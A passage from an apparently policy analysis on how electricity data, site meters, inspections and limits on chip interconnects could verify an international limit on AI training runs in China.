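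City and district figures are more sensitive. Huanqiu reports that data-center electricity use in Shenzhen's Guangming district rose 85 percent in May 2026, while the city's rose 20 percent. In Shaoguan, a grid official told Lin that every 10,000 standard racks add about 25 MW of load, so a 100 MW cluster would add as much load as about 40,000 new racks.

Even with local figures, an analyst has to know what else opened. The average load of Ulanqab's internet data services rose by about 420 MW in the year to the first half of 2026. At 70 percent load, the three VNET buildings that Epoch AI thinks opened in late 2025 would account for about 180 MW of this. The remaining 240 MW could be one AI cluster or a dozen ordinary data halls. Under good conditions, local figures could reveal a cluster of about 100 MW, while the national total could miss a project of more than 1 GW, and neither would show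 what the chips were doing.

### What this means for verifying a limit on training

Aggregate data are better at contradicting claims about large amounts of computing than claims about restraint.

| Claim | Could aggregate data contradict it? | Evidence that could test it directly |
|---|---|---|
| China ran 10 million H100e at full power in 2025 | Yes, at 2 kilowatts each and a PUE of 1.4 they would have used 245 TWh | Chip counts, site meters |
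| All AI data centers have shut down | Yes, probably within months | Site meters, inspection |
| A new gigawatt campus is standing idle | Yes, with city figures | Site meter, inspection |
| All large-scale training has stopped | No | Declarations, inspection |
| No run exceeded 10²⁶ operations | No | Records of each run, checks on the chips |
| A site only serves users | No | Network measurements, reruns of its work |

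Shutting down all of China's AI chips at the end of 2025 would have cut the country's data-center load by about a fifth, assuming they were all in service and drawing 70 percent of their maximum power. Stopping only the training counted in ChinaTalk's estimate would have cut it by about 0.5 percent, or less if the owners used the chips for inference instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a complete shutdown would be very costly because the same chips may support valuable services. So negotiators would probably want to permit inference, but electricity data can't distinguish it from training.

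Site meters would be most useful when combined with operators' declarations of training runs. By Epoch AI's factors, a declared run of 10 million H100-hours should use about 13 GWh. If the meter recorded 60 GWh over the same period, the operator would have to explain the other 47 GWh. Chinese grid companies already collect such readings, so this check would require access to existing data more than new equipment.

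Inspectors would still have to look inside the data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for on-site inspectors, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images for undeclared sites.

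The draft treaty considers limiting the speed of links between chips to permit inference but prevent large-scale training. Cunningham's analysis suggests that serving a model as large as DeepSeek's V4 works best on groups of 384 closely connected Ascend chips, so a limit would have to allow fast links within groups of that size. The limit would also do little to restrict reinforcement learning, which can generate answers on many separate copies of a model.

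Ríos and colleagues explain that rerunning a model on a different type of chip can noticeably alter its output, because different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Inspectors would need the same type of chip as the operator, or an agreed tolerance for differences in output.

Inspectors could save effort by exempting sites with too few chips for a large training run, but both *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warn that progress in distributed training could let developers combine small clusters for such a run. As developers get better at this, an agreement would have to cover more of China's thousands of computing centers.
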